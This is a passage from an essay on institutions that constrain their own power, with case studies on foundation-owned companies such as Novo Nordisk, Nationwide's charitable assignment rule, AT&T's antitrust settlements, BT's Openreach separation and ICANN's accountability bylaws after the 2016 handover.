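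Still, much has lasted. The foundation may not sell its shares in either company, or let in other shareholders, unless the company's survival is at stake and every member of two separate bodies agrees. It has also capped its own income at a level few other owners have accepted. If a company's own capital is 20 percent of its balance sheet or less, the foundation receives no dividend, and even above 40 percent it may take no more than 14 percent of the year's profit. On a profit of €1 billion, it could take at most €140 million, and the rest would stay in the business.

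### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation keeps control

Zeiss has no outside shareholders, which makes control simple. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, known for the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has sold most of its shares to the public, and a foundation controls it all the same. It does so through two classes of shares. Each A share carries ten votes and each B share carries one. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* gives the size of each class, and Novo Holdings, the company through which the foundation holds its stake, puts that stake at 28.1 percent of all shares. From these figures one can work out who has the votes:

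| Shares | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A shares, all held for the foundation | 24.1% | 76.0% |
| B shares held for the foundation | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| B shares held by everyone else | 71.9% | 22.7% |

A hostile bidder could buy every share on the market and still have less than a quarter of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could not sell the bidder its A shares at any price, because its articles forbid it to part with them and, as it explains, require it to keep control. The foundation had 72.7 percent of the votes at the end of 2012. That percentage has since risen without large purchases, because the company has bought back and canceled many B shares while the number of A shares has stayed the same.

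For a long time the foundation had little reason to use this power openly. Then Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price fell by more than half from its 2024 peak. The company replaced its chief executive in summer 2025. That autumn the board proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on October 21 that the two sides could not agree. Given the foundation's votes, the directors saw no point in a fight. Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors agreed to leave, and five of the twelve board members remained. Someone with nearly 20 years in the business told Fortune (2025) that they could not recall such a large shake-up at once in a company of that size.

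Shareholders met on November 14 to elect the replacements. Some investors protested about how the foundation was running things, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025), but the result was never in doubt. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. He already chaired both the foundation and Novo Holdings, according to Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*. Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk brings back former CEO to lead board* reports that he promised to look after all shareholders' interests and planned to stay for three years at most.

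### Whether this limits power or moves it

The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk can stop the company's managers, as its dispute with seven directors showed. But the investors who supplied most of the capital cannot stop the foundation from choosing the board. Foundation ownership has therefore limited the managers' power while protecting the people who run the foundation from investors.

Those people do face some restraints. Danish authorities supervise foundations and must approve changes to their charters. The company's employees elect four directors, and all four kept their seats in 2025. Other shareholders can also block some decisions. According to Novo Nordisk, changing the company's articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. The foundation has enough votes but far too little capital to do this alone if other shareholders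 take part. Its trustees cannot keep the profits for themselves, because the money must go to the company or to the foundation's scientific and humanitarian purposes.

None of this obliges the foundation to hold the company back. In 2025 it changed the board because it thought the board was responding too slowly to commercial trouble, much as an impatient investor might have done. That may have been good for the company, but it did not test whether the foundation would give up profit for a purpose. Abbe's statute went further, because it specified particular duties the companies owed their workers and let those workers sue. Anyone who hopes that the OpenAI Foundation, or any other nonprofit that appoints a company's directors, will restrain the company therefore needs to know what its charter requires and who can enforce it.

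### How foundation-owned companies perform

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen 1996) examined the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those with private owners or dispersed shareholders. Later research in Denmark and Germany has mostly found them no worse than other companies, or a little better. Standard economic theory predicts that they would be wasteful and do worse, because nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the business does well, and no shareholder can dismiss the board when it does badly.

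*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies change owners much less often than other companies, borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Advocates of this kind of ownership often say that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies reach the age of 40, against about 10 percent of other companies.

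It is hard to know how much of that gap the foundations caused, because founders usually set them up late in life, for companies that have already done well. If every company had a 3 percent chance of failing each year, whoever owned it, about 30 percent of new companies would reach the age of 40. Under the same odds, if foundations took over only companies that were already 20 years old, about 54 percent of those would reach 40 without any help from the foundations. Researchers can adjust for a company's age, but it is much harder to adjust for the possibility that founders choose a foundation because their business is unusually sound, or because they are unusually patient and would have run it cautiously anyway.

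One remedy is to compare each foundation-owned company with a similar one that has ordinary owners. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project to do this with an international database. Matching can account for size, industry and age, but not for a founder's character. The Carlsberg Foundation also has an interest in the result, because it controls the brewer Carlsberg.

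Some evidence covers conduct as well as profit. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* summarizes a 28-country study that its author co-wrote. The study found that foundation-owned companies score about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. The same selection problem applies, and these ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

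It may be most useful to compare foundations with one another. Among 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008, those with more separation between the foundation's board and the company's management did better. A more separate foundation can judge the company more impartially. By that standard, Novo Nordisk took a risk by making the foundation's chair the chair of its own board, regardless of his experience.

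Overall, the research gives good reason to think that a company can survive for decades without owners who profit from it. It provides much less evidence about whether the company will use that freedom for anything except staying in business.

### British building societies and their windfalls

A building society is a British mutual that takes savings and lends them as mortgages. Its savers and borrowers are its members. Over a century or more, the larger societies had built up big reserves from their profits, and no member had a claim to them as long as the society stayed mutual.

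The Building Societies Act 1986 changed that by letting a society convert into a bank. To float on the stock market, a society needed 75 percent of the votes cast by savers and a majority of the borrowers who voted. If members approved, they would receive free shares, or cash if an existing bank bought the society. People who had joined only a year earlier could share out what earlier generations had left, and future members would get nothing. The members who could vote to remove the limit also stood to gain most from removing it, which is about the worst arrangement for keeping a limit in place.

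Ten societies took the opportunity:

| Society | Converted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander, a Spanish bank, bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | 1995 | Converted by selling itself to Lloyds Bank |
| National & Provincial | 1996 | Converted by selling itself to Abbey National |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001; Lloyds TSB rescued the combined bank in 2009 |
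| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | 1997 | Converted by selling itself to Bank of Ireland |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalized it in 2008 after a run by depositors |
| Birmingham Midshires | 1999 | Converted by selling itself to Halifax |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | In 2008 the government took over its mortgages and Santander its savings business |

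None of them is still an independent bank. In most cases the directors proposed the conversion, but at Bradford & Bingley they opposed it. Stephen Major, a plumber from Northern Ireland, put forward a resolution to convert, and the members passed it.

Conversion probably contributed to the two collapses. British law requires a building society to raise at least half its funds from its members. Northern Rock was no longer bound by that rule after it converted. By 2007 it depended on the money markets for most of its funds, and it could not carry on when those markets froze. But mutual ownership did not guarantee safety. The Dunfermline, a Scottish society that had never converted, failed in 2009 after a series of bad commercial loans.

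### Nationwide's rule of 1997

Nationwide was the biggest society that wanted to stay mutual. By 1997 it was struggling with "carpetbaggers", people who opened an account only in hope of a windfall. In June it stopped opening new accounts after receiving 25,000 applications a day, as The Independent reported. Five members who favored conversion stood for the board in July and lost heavily, but the applications kept coming. Nationwide then required high opening balances, which also put off children and other small savers.

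Its solution, from November 3, was to require new members to sign over any future windfall to a charity, the Nationwide Foundation. Under Nationwide's *Charitable assignment*, a new member gives up every benefit of a conversion or takeover except the legal right to have their savings turned into an ordinary deposit. Anyone who was a member on November 2 and has remained one ever since is exempt.

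Invented but plausible numbers can illustrate how this affected a member's incentives. Suppose a conversion would give each member £1,000 in shares, while a mutual pays savers slightly better rates because it has no shareholders to pay. Suppose those rates are worth £40 a year to an ordinary saver who plans to stay for ten years. A carpetbagger plans to leave at once, so he doesn't care about the rates.

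| Member | Windfall | Better rates lost | Gain if the society converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpetbagger who joined before the rule | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
| Ordinary saver who joined before the rule | £1,000 | £400 | £600 |
| Carpetbagger who joined after the rule | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Ordinary saver who joined after the rule | £0 | £400 | −£400 |

Before the rule, even contented savers had a good reason to vote for conversion. The rule removed carpetbaggers' reason to join and gave new savers a reason to vote against conversion.

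The rule did not change the incentives of Nationwide's existing members, who were exempt, and in July 1998 a motion to convert failed only narrowly. But every year some of those members died or closed their accounts, and the members who replaced them would get no windfall from a conversion. Once these newer members cast more than a quarter of savers' votes, they could block a flotation on their own by all voting against it. The temptation to convert therefore shrinks over time, just as a foundation that is spending its endowment becomes less tempted to keep operating.

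The rule is also hard to reverse. A later board could stop asking new members to sign, but the rights already signed over belong to a charity, whose trustees may not simply give them back. The charity would receive a fortune if Nationwide ever converted, so it has a financial interest in the conversion the rule is meant to prevent, but it has no say in the members' vote.

Other societies copied the idea with variations. Cumberland Building Society's *Windfall rights* describes a version from November 1998 that new savers cannot revoke. Under Newbury Building Society's *Charitable Assignment*, a member's windfall goes to charity only during the first five years of membership. That is enough to discourage short-term speculators, but after five years a Newbury member has the same temptation as a Nationwide member had in 1996.

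It is hard to say how much the rule contributed to what followed. The windfall conversions stopped after Bradford & Bingley, partly because most of the large societies had already converted, and the 2008 crash made the banks they had become look much less attractive. Nationwide is still a mutual. In 2024 it bought Virgin Money, which had taken over Northern Rock's branches and savers, so part of one converted society has returned to member ownership.

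Nationwide's members did not get a vote on that £2.9 billion purchase, and some complained. The 1997 rule had removed their reason to sell the society without giving them any more say in how its directors ran it.

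## Telephone and computer monopolies that agreed to separate their businesses, 1913 to today

AT&T, IBM and the British telephone company BT gave up parts of their businesses because a government might otherwise have taken more, whereas Ernst Abbe and Nationwide's directors were trying to stop outsiders from taking over a business.

Most of these bargains involved structural separation, which means splitting an organization so that one part cannot use its position to favor another. A government might want this for local telephone lines because long-distance companies need them to reach their customers. If the owner of the lines also sells long-distance calls, it can overcharge its rivals or connect them slowly. A regulator can order equal treatment, but it must then check thousands of small decisions by people who have a reason to cheat. That reason largely disappears if a separate company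 owns the lines. In the formula given earlier, fines raise the cost of breaking a limit (pL), while separation reduces the gain from breaking it (G).

AT&T made three bargains with the American government:

| Bargain | What the government might have done | What AT&T gave up | What AT&T kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913, a letter | Sue, or take over the telephone system | Western Union, and some freedom to buy or shut out rivals | Its local monopolies and its equipment maker, Western Electric |
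| 1956, a court order | Separate Western Electric and split it in three | Royalties on existing patents, and the right to enter other industries | The whole telephone system, including Western Electric |
| 1982, a court order | Take away Western Electric and the local telephone companies | The local telephone companies | Long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs, its research arm |

### The Kingsbury Commitment

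By 1913 AT&T had bought many local telephone companies and was refusing to connect independent ones to its long-distance network, the best in the country. It also controlled Western Union, the telegraph company. The Justice Department was investigating, and the postmaster general had just urged Congress to take over the telephone and telegraph lines. On December 19 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the attorney general that AT&T would give up its Western Union shares and, on certain conditions, connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. It would also stop buying competitors if the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, objected.

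President Wilson wrote to the attorney general the same day that it was "very gratifying that the company should thus volunteer" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913). George Perkins, a businessman who wanted federal supervision of large companies, was less impressed. In *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (Jane Addams Digital Edition), he pointed out that an independent company would have to supply the connecting lines, let AT&T's employees handle the calls, and pay ten cents a call on top of the usual charge. He expected worse service, higher prices, or a telephone system that would "go on substantially as it now is".

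AT&T gave up Western Union under its 1913 commitment, but it did not agree to connect its local exchanges with competing ones, so a small rival still could not offer its customers calls to AT&T's customers across town. The commitment was also only a letter, so if AT&T broke it, the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue.

In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which treated telephone service as a natural monopoly, meaning a business that one company can run more cheaply than several. The act let AT&T buy competitors with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which granted 271 of AT&T's 274 requests between 1921 and 1934. The sale of Western Union had lasted, but AT&T's promise about future purchases barely restrained it once the government no longer wanted competition.

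### The 1956 decree

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric, so other manufacturers had few customers. The government also wanted access to AT&T's patents and competitive bidding for equipment.

The government got patent licensing but not its other demands. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how AT&T avoided them. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, helped AT&T get the case frozen during the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T sent a list whose only major item was patent licensing. The decree both sides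 signed in January 1956 largely followed that list, but also banned AT&T from entering any business outside telecommunications.

Investors seem to have been relieved. By early 1954 AT&T's shares had outperformed the rest of the Dow Jones index by about 11 percent, with a sharp rise in March, around the time the company met the attorney general about a settlement. When the decree came two years later, it hardly moved the price.

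AT&T had to license for free any patents issued before the decree, but it could charge "reasonable" royalties on later ones. From early 1955, the patent office issued AT&T's pending patents more slowly than comparable ones from other companies. Watzinger and colleagues suspect that AT&T was delaying them until it could charge for them. A company may be able to weaken even a clear cutoff if it knows the date in advance and can influence what happens before it.

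### What happened to the open patents

The decree opened 7,820 patents, 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. About 42 percent of the opened patents mainly concerned telecommunications. The rest covered fields such as electronics and industrial machinery, because Bell Labs did basic science and had worked on radar and other military projects during the Second World War.

To test whether free licensing helped other inventors, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's. They compared 4,533 AT&T patents from before the 1949 lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other companies, each matched to an AT&T patent by year, technical field and number of citations received by 1949. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. The rates diverged in 1955, once companies could have known that free licensing was coming.

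Without the decree, an AT&T patent would have received an estimated 0.115 citations a year from 1955 to 1960. It actually received about 0.135, or 17 percent more. The increase was 32 percent for citations from young, small companies and individual inventors, and about 6 percent for citations from everyone else. Small companies had previously found it harder to get a license because AT&T preferred to trade patents and they had few to offer.

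The researchers found no increase within telecommunications. An inventor could now use AT&T's patents to make a better telephone, but AT&T's local companies would neither buy it nor connect it to their lines. Watzinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version of the study they published in 2020. The decree was supposed to open telecommunications but failed to, and it did most good in industries where AT&T had no business to protect.

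The economist Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, thinks the decree deserves little credit even for that. AT&T already licensed its inventions widely, because it bought a lot of electrical equipment and wanted its suppliers to improve. In 1952, four years before the decree, 35 companies each paid $25,000 to attend a Bell Labs symposium on the transistor. He also thinks the company had already decided to stay out of unrelated businesses.

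He is probably right that the transistor would have spread anyway. But AT&T had been charging royalties of 1 to 6 percent on sales, and free licenses seem to have mattered to companies that did not already have a license. Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had patent agreements with AT&T and gained nothing from the decree, and their citations of AT&T's patents did not increase. If a general surge of interest in electronics had caused the rise in other companies' citations, it should have shown up in these four companies' patents too. Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, since patent examiners add some of them, but examiners had no obvious reason to treat these four companies differently.

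### The 1982 settlement

By the 1970s AT&T faced new competitors, including MCI, which sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local lines to reach customers. MCI complained that AT&T overcharged for those lines. In 1974 the Justice Department sued again, asking the court to separate AT&T from both Western Electric and its local telephone companies.

AT&T tried the defense that had worked in the 1950s, that a breakup would harm national security. According to *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, the Defense Department again gave this warning. A task force from several cabinet departments told President Reagan to drop the case. But William Baxter, the law professor who ran the antitrust division, refused, and the attorney general backed him, mainly because he was annoyed that other departments were interfering.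 In September 1981 the trial judge, Harold Greene, declined to dismiss the case, writing that the government's evidence showed AT&T had broken the law "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". Greene had not yet heard all of AT&T's defense, but the company's executives began to think seriously about settling.

AT&T chose with some care which businesses to give up. Long-distance profits had been subsidizing local service, and competition was about to reduce those profits. Without the subsidy, the local companies would be worth less to AT&T, which saw its future in Western Electric and Bell Labs. In January 1982, it agreed to give up the local companies. In return, it was released from the 1956 decree and could sell computers. Most newspapers called the agreement a victory for AT&T.

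The new court order was much more demanding than Kingsbury's letter. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) required the local companies to offer every long-distance carrier access equal to AT&T's in type, quality and price, and barred AT&T from ever buying them back. Managers responsible for these matters had to sign a statement acknowledging that they could be imprisoned for contempt if they violated the order. Greene kept the power to enforce the order himself.

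The split took effect on January 1, 1984, and created seven regional companies, the "Baby Bells". In *AT&T: Practical Lessons From the Impossible Breakup*, Kwoka and Ndungu (2026) cite the speed of the breakup as evidence against the common claim that large companies are too intertwined to separate.

This time, invention in telecommunications did increase. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that the breakup raised patenting in AT&T's fields by 19 percent compared with similar technologies (plausible range 7 to 31 percent). AT&T and its former subsidiaries filed about 24 percent fewer patents than they otherwise would have, though not fewer important ones, and other companies more than made up the difference. The local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58 percent in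 1986, when they were free to choose their suppliers.

Together, the two patent studies support separating a company's businesses over setting rules for its conduct. In 1956 AT&T had to share its technology but still had a reason to exclude other manufacturers, and they remained excluded. The 1984 separation removed that reason, because the people buying the equipment no longer worked for the company selling it.

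The breakup also raised local telephone bills, and customers reported that service got worse. In slides from a hearing at the U.S. Department of Justice, a skeptic argued that long-distance prices fell faster in Canada and the European Union, which did not break up their telephone companies this way. This is a fair challenge to the claim that cheaper calls required the breakup, but it does not explain the rise in patents.

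Congress ended the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and the separated companies began to merge. One Baby Bell, SBC, bought two others. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself for $16 billion, 23 years after Greene's order had barred AT&T from buying a local company. SBC took AT&T's name and bought another Baby Bell the next year. Two more had already become part of Verizon. But the old monopoly did not come back. Customers could choose among several large telephone companies, and mobile phones had made the local wire much less important.

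### IBM's software

In the 1960s IBM, the dominant computer maker, gave customers its software at no extra charge, which made it hard for anyone else to sell programs. In December 1968 IBM announced that it would change this practice, and in 1969 it began charging separately for many programs, a step known as unbundling. It kept supplying operating systems free, arguing that the machines could not run without them. It cut hardware prices by only 3 percent, which angered customers who had been paying for the software through the price of the hardware.

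Hugh Williams, a member of the IBM group that planned the change, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985) that IBM had acted "primarily to avoid a Justice Department suit". Another computer maker, Control Data, was already suing IBM. He thought IBM would have waited another five years without legal pressure, and many people there doubted that software was a business at all.

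Langlois argues that IBM would have unbundled anyway. Other manufacturers had started selling equipment that worked with IBM's machines and could run its free software, so IBM was paying to write programs for its competitors' customers. Programming was also taking up a growing share of its budget. He quotes Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer, who wrote in his memoir that management wanted the change "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit".

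These accounts differ mostly about timing. Langlois accepts that the threat may have hurried IBM, and Williams thought the change was inevitable. If Williams's guess of five years is about right, the threat gave independent software companies a much earlier start but did not make IBM act permanently against its interests. That may be why the change lasted. IBM gradually came to see software as a source of profit and charged for one new product after another.

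Unbundling failed to prevent the lawsuit. The Justice Department sued in January 1969, six weeks after IBM's announcement, and the case lasted thirteen years. Baxter dropped it as "without merit" on January 8, 1982, the same day AT&T agreed to its breakup.

### BT and Openreach

BT, once a state monopoly, owned the lines into most British homes and sold telephone and internet service over them. Its competitors had to rent those lines. In 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, was considering whether to refer the market to the Competition Commission, which had the power to break BT up. BT offered legally binding undertakings in place of a referral. It put the lines into a new division, Openreach, which had to offer every provider the same products on the same terms.

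Under this functional separation, Openreach had its own job and rules but remained part of BT. *Openreach to legally separate from BT* (2017), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that competition improved but BT still influenced important decisions at Openreach. A rule requiring equal terms covers the products Openreach already sells. It does much less about the choice of where to build next, which can favor BT even if every customer then pays the same price. In a February 2016 review, Ofcom concluded that the arrangement had not done enough to stop BT from discriminating against its rivals.

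BT proposed changes to Openreach's governance in July 2016, but Ofcom replied that they did not fully meet its concerns. In November, according to Ofcom's *Notice of release of undertakings given by British Telecommunications plc*, the regulator announced that it would formally require legal separation. On March 10, 2017, BT agreed to make Openreach a distinct company with its own staff, management and strategy, and a legal purpose of serving all customers equally. The change affected about 32,000 employees.

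BT still owned Openreach, so its shareholders would still gain if Openreach favored BT, which was the incentive that Ofcom had complained about. Competitors had wanted a more complete breakup, according to TechCentral's *BT agrees to split off Openreach* (2017). An analyst quoted in Digital Look's *BT and Ofcom agree legal separation of Openreach, 'bullet dodged' analysts say* pointed out that BT's chief executive could still veto the choice of Openreach's chief executive. In 2018 Ofcom wrote in *Progress on delivering a more independent Openreach* that it was "broadly satisfied", although some doubts remained about how independently Openreach acted in practice.

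### Bargaining under threat

ISPreview's *Ofcom and BT Reach Voluntary Agreement on Openreach's Future* (2017) called BT's decision voluntary, while the news report *BT Group agrees to separate broadband unit* (2017) described Ofcom as "forcing BT into the changes". Both descriptions are reasonable, because BT could have refused and fought, but it had not chosen to be in the dispute. Limits accepted under such pressure still count as self-imposed, but they are poor evidence that a company would limit itself if nobody were threatening it.

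How much a company will give up in a settlement depends on what it expects to lose by fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 40 percent chance that a court will take away businesses worth $10 billion, and expects to spend $500 million on the trial. Fighting costs it $4.5 billion on average, so it should accept any settlement that costs less. If a friendlier government takes office and the chance falls to 10 percent, fighting costs only $1.5 billion on average, and the company will offer much less. This is roughly what happened to the 1949 case after Eisenhower's election. AT&T hoped for the same result in 1981, but Baxter's refusal left it at risk of a court-ordered breakup.

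A government also needs to know whether the company has kept its promises. It can easily check whether AT&T has sold its Western Union shares or stopped charging for a patent. But a company that writes the first draft of a settlement will look for concessions that are easy to check and give up little of value to it. AT&T's patent concession in 1956 met both criteria, and it let the company keep the purchasing arrangements that had caused the lawsuit.

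Promises about future behavior are the first to weaken when the threat fades, as AT&T's purchases after 1921 show. A completed sale lasts longer, because the company would need money and permission to reverse it. But the telephone mergers after 1996 show that a change in the law can make permission much easier to get.

The ban on entering other businesses is the main exception. AT&T's managers thought it mattered little in 1956, when few people expected computers to be important to a telephone company. By 1981 it was keeping the company out of one of the fastest-growing industries in the world. AT&T had spent years lobbying Congress to free it from the ban, which it could not drop on its own because a court had ordered it. AT&T finally gave up its local telephone companies to get the Justice Department to agree to lift the ban.

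## Handing over the internet's address system, 1998 to 2020

In 2016 the American government gave up a power over the internet's address system that no regulator could have forced it to surrender, whereas AT&T had given up businesses because the government threatened it.

### What the root is

The domain name system translates the names people use, such as example.org, into the numbers computers use to find each other on the internet. A computer looking up example.org for the first time queries a root server for the location of the .org directory, then queries that directory for the location of example.org. The root servers all use the same small file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain, such as .org, .com or .uk, and the servers responsible for it.

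Anyone who controlled this file could cut off a country's domain by deleting one entry. The country's websites would keep running, but within days most people could no longer reach them by name. The United States never did this, but it did use its influence in 2005, when the Commerce Department asked for a delay in approving .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. The domain was not approved until 2011.

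The U.S. government's power was also limited in practice, because the organizations that run root servers, some of them outside the United States, use the official file by choice. If Washington had abused its position, other countries could have set up a rival root. The government was therefore giving up a power that it could not have used much without losing it.

### The contract and the handover

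The American government had this role because its research agencies had paid for the early internet. In June 1998 the Commerce Department committed to letting the private sector take over, and hoped to finish by September 2000. In the autumn of 1998 a new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took on the work, first under a memorandum of understanding and later under a contract. ICANN handled requests to change the root zone file. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, checked the requests, and the company Verisign made the changes.

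The government had leverage over ICANN because their contract kept expiring. In March 2012 NTIA rejected every bid for the next one, including ICANN's, and ICANN won it that July only after bidding again. William III was in much the same position, since he had to keep asking Parliament for the customs duties.

On March 14, 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role in overseeing the address system. It asked ICANN to coordinate a plan with broad support from the people and companies that depended on the system. The plan had to preserve the "multistakeholder model", in which engineers, businesses, governments and users make decisions together. It also had to keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of its customers and keep the internet open. NTIA would judge whether the plan met these requirements. It also ruled out any plan that would put a government or intergovernmental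 organization in its place, a condition that anyone could check.

Milton Mueller, a professor who studies internet governance, warned that ICANN, like any organization, "wants to achieve autonomy and strengthen itself" (CircleID, 2014). He thought other forces in the internet community would have to keep ICANN in check.

Many Republicans in Congress opposed the handover. Spending laws barred NTIA from using its money to complete it, and NTIA extended the contract by a year, to September 30, 2016. That September, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a new ban to a bill to fund the government. He argued that the handover would help Russia, China and Iran censor the internet. Congress passed the bill without the ban. The attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas then sued, arguing that the government could not give away federal property without Congress's approval. A federal judge in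 Texas refused to block the handover on September 30, and the contract expired that night.

Cruz's argument was weak, because the root zone lists top-level domains, not individual pages, and China was already censoring the internet without controlling the root zone. Mueller's worry was more serious. ICANN would no longer have to win its contract again every few years, so someone else had to be able to stop it.

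### The rules that replaced the contract

ICANN's new bylaws took effect on October 1, 2016. They gave several powers to an "Empowered Community" of five bodies that already advised ICANN or made policy within it. One represents the regional registries that hand out internet numbers, one represents the managers of country domains such as .uk, one represents individual users, and one represents governments. The fifth covers generic domains such as .com and includes the companies that sell names and some of their customers.

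The current version of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* sets these thresholds:

| Action | Bodies needed to force a public forum | Bodies needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 2 | 4 |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 2 | 3 |
| Remove one of the eight directors chosen by a nominating committee | 2 | 3 |
| Remove one of the seven directors chosen by a particular body | That body alone | That body, by a three-quarters majority |
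| Remove the whole board except the president | 3 | 4 |

Unless a body is removing its own director, the attempt also fails if more than one of the five objects.

To block a budget, someone must persuade one of the five bodies to adopt a petition within 21 days of the board's notice. That body then has seven days to find a second body to support it. If it does, ICANN holds a public forum within the next 21 days, and the five bodies have another 21 days to decide. The process takes up to ten weeks. A body that misses the last deadline counts as abstaining, so a budget goes through unless four bodies actively oppose it.

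The rules are unusually hard for ICANN's board to escape. Before taking a seat, every director except the president signs a letter of resignation that takes effect automatically if the community votes to remove that director. The community can sue ICANN, and ICANN has agreed not to argue that the community is not a legal entity. The board cannot change these rules alone, because they are "fundamental" bylaws, which can be changed only with the community's approval.

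### How the community has used its powers

The community has used its power of approval but has never blocked anything. According to the trade publication BTW Media, it approved changes to fundamental bylaws in 2023 and again in July 2026, when four bodies voted in favor and the governments abstained.

The first attempt at a formal challenge to the board came almost nine years after the handover. ICANN's bylaws call for a community-run review of its accountability and transparency every five years. The third ended in 2020. The board postponed the fourth by a year, then delayed it indefinitely in May 2025. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents users, petitioned for a formal challenge and accused the board of "usurping" the community (Murphy, 2025, *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*). None of the other four community groups supported the petition. The country-domain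 managers objected that ICANN was stuck in a "vicious cycle" of reviews and should first rethink the whole system (Murphy, 2025, *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*).

In May 2026 the board went further and approved a bylaw change setting rules for keeping the reviews suspended. ALAC, the users' body, complained in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that ICANN was changing its obligations only after long delays in meeting them. It calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last one. ALAC again failed to find a second supporter, and its petition lapsed on June 9, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026). Nobody petitioned against that year's budgets. The community had not tried to remove a director before 2025, and ICANN's list of its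 letters in 2026 shows no attempt since.

The country-domain managers may well be right that the reviews had become wasteful. Most people in these bodies are volunteers or have other jobs, and reviews take up a lot of their time. But these people are supposed to enforce the limit, and the workload gives them a reason to let it lapse. An outside enforcer may release an organization from a limit because enforcing it is tiresome, even if nobody pays the enforcer to do so.

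BTW Media argues that counting successful challenges understates the community's power, because the threat of removal may stop a board from doing something outrageous. That is plausible, though nobody can observe the decisions a board was deterred from making. The bylaws seem better at stopping a sudden, obvious abuse than a series of delays.

### The offer for .org

The largest commercial test of ICANN's restraint came from the contract to run .org, the domain that most charities use. In 2002 ICANN chose the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access and standards, to take over the domain. ICANN's criteria included affordable prices. The society set up another nonprofit, the Public Interest Registry (PIR), to run .org. In 2018 PIR took in nearly $95 million and passed more than $48 million to the Internet Society.

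PIR's contract had capped increases in the wholesale price of .org domains at 10 percent a year. ICANN removed the cap when it renewed the contract in June 2019, to match its standard terms for newer domains. More than 3,000 public comments opposed the change and six supported it, according to *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020).

On November 13, 2019, less than five months later, PIR announced that the Internet Society had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company and take on a $360 million loan, almost four times its yearly revenue, to help pay for the purchase.

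The sellers had a reasonable case. The Internet Society depended on one business for most of its money, and demand for domain names could fall. The sale would give it an endowment of about $1 billion, which it could invest across many industries. Spending 5 percent of that a year would provide $50 million, slightly more than PIR had been paying it. PIR existed partly to fund the society, as the domain company Clarivate points out, so the society's directors could argue that they had a duty to accept the offer. Nobody at the society would own the proceeds, which would have to go to its charitable work. For-profit companies already ran many other domains, including .com.

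Ethos also offered to bind itself. It would write a cap into PIR's contract, limiting price increases to an average of 10 percent a year until June 2027. A new Stewardship Council could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and the use of customers' data. PIR would also set up a fund for .org users and publish a yearly report on how well it kept these promises.

Critics doubted that this was enough. PIR had about $50 million a year left over for grants, a return of a little over 4 percent on $1.13 billion, before tax and interest. An investor wanting more than that would have to raise prices, cut costs or find something new to sell. The proposed limits would have let prices roughly double over eight years. Many charities would have had to pay the higher prices, because it is hard to change a web address after using it for two decades.

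A coalition of 824 nonprofits, including the Girl Scouts, signed a letter about the sale of the .ORG registry. ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee and several members of Congress also raised concerns. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of the registry, called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020).

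### The attorney general and the refusal

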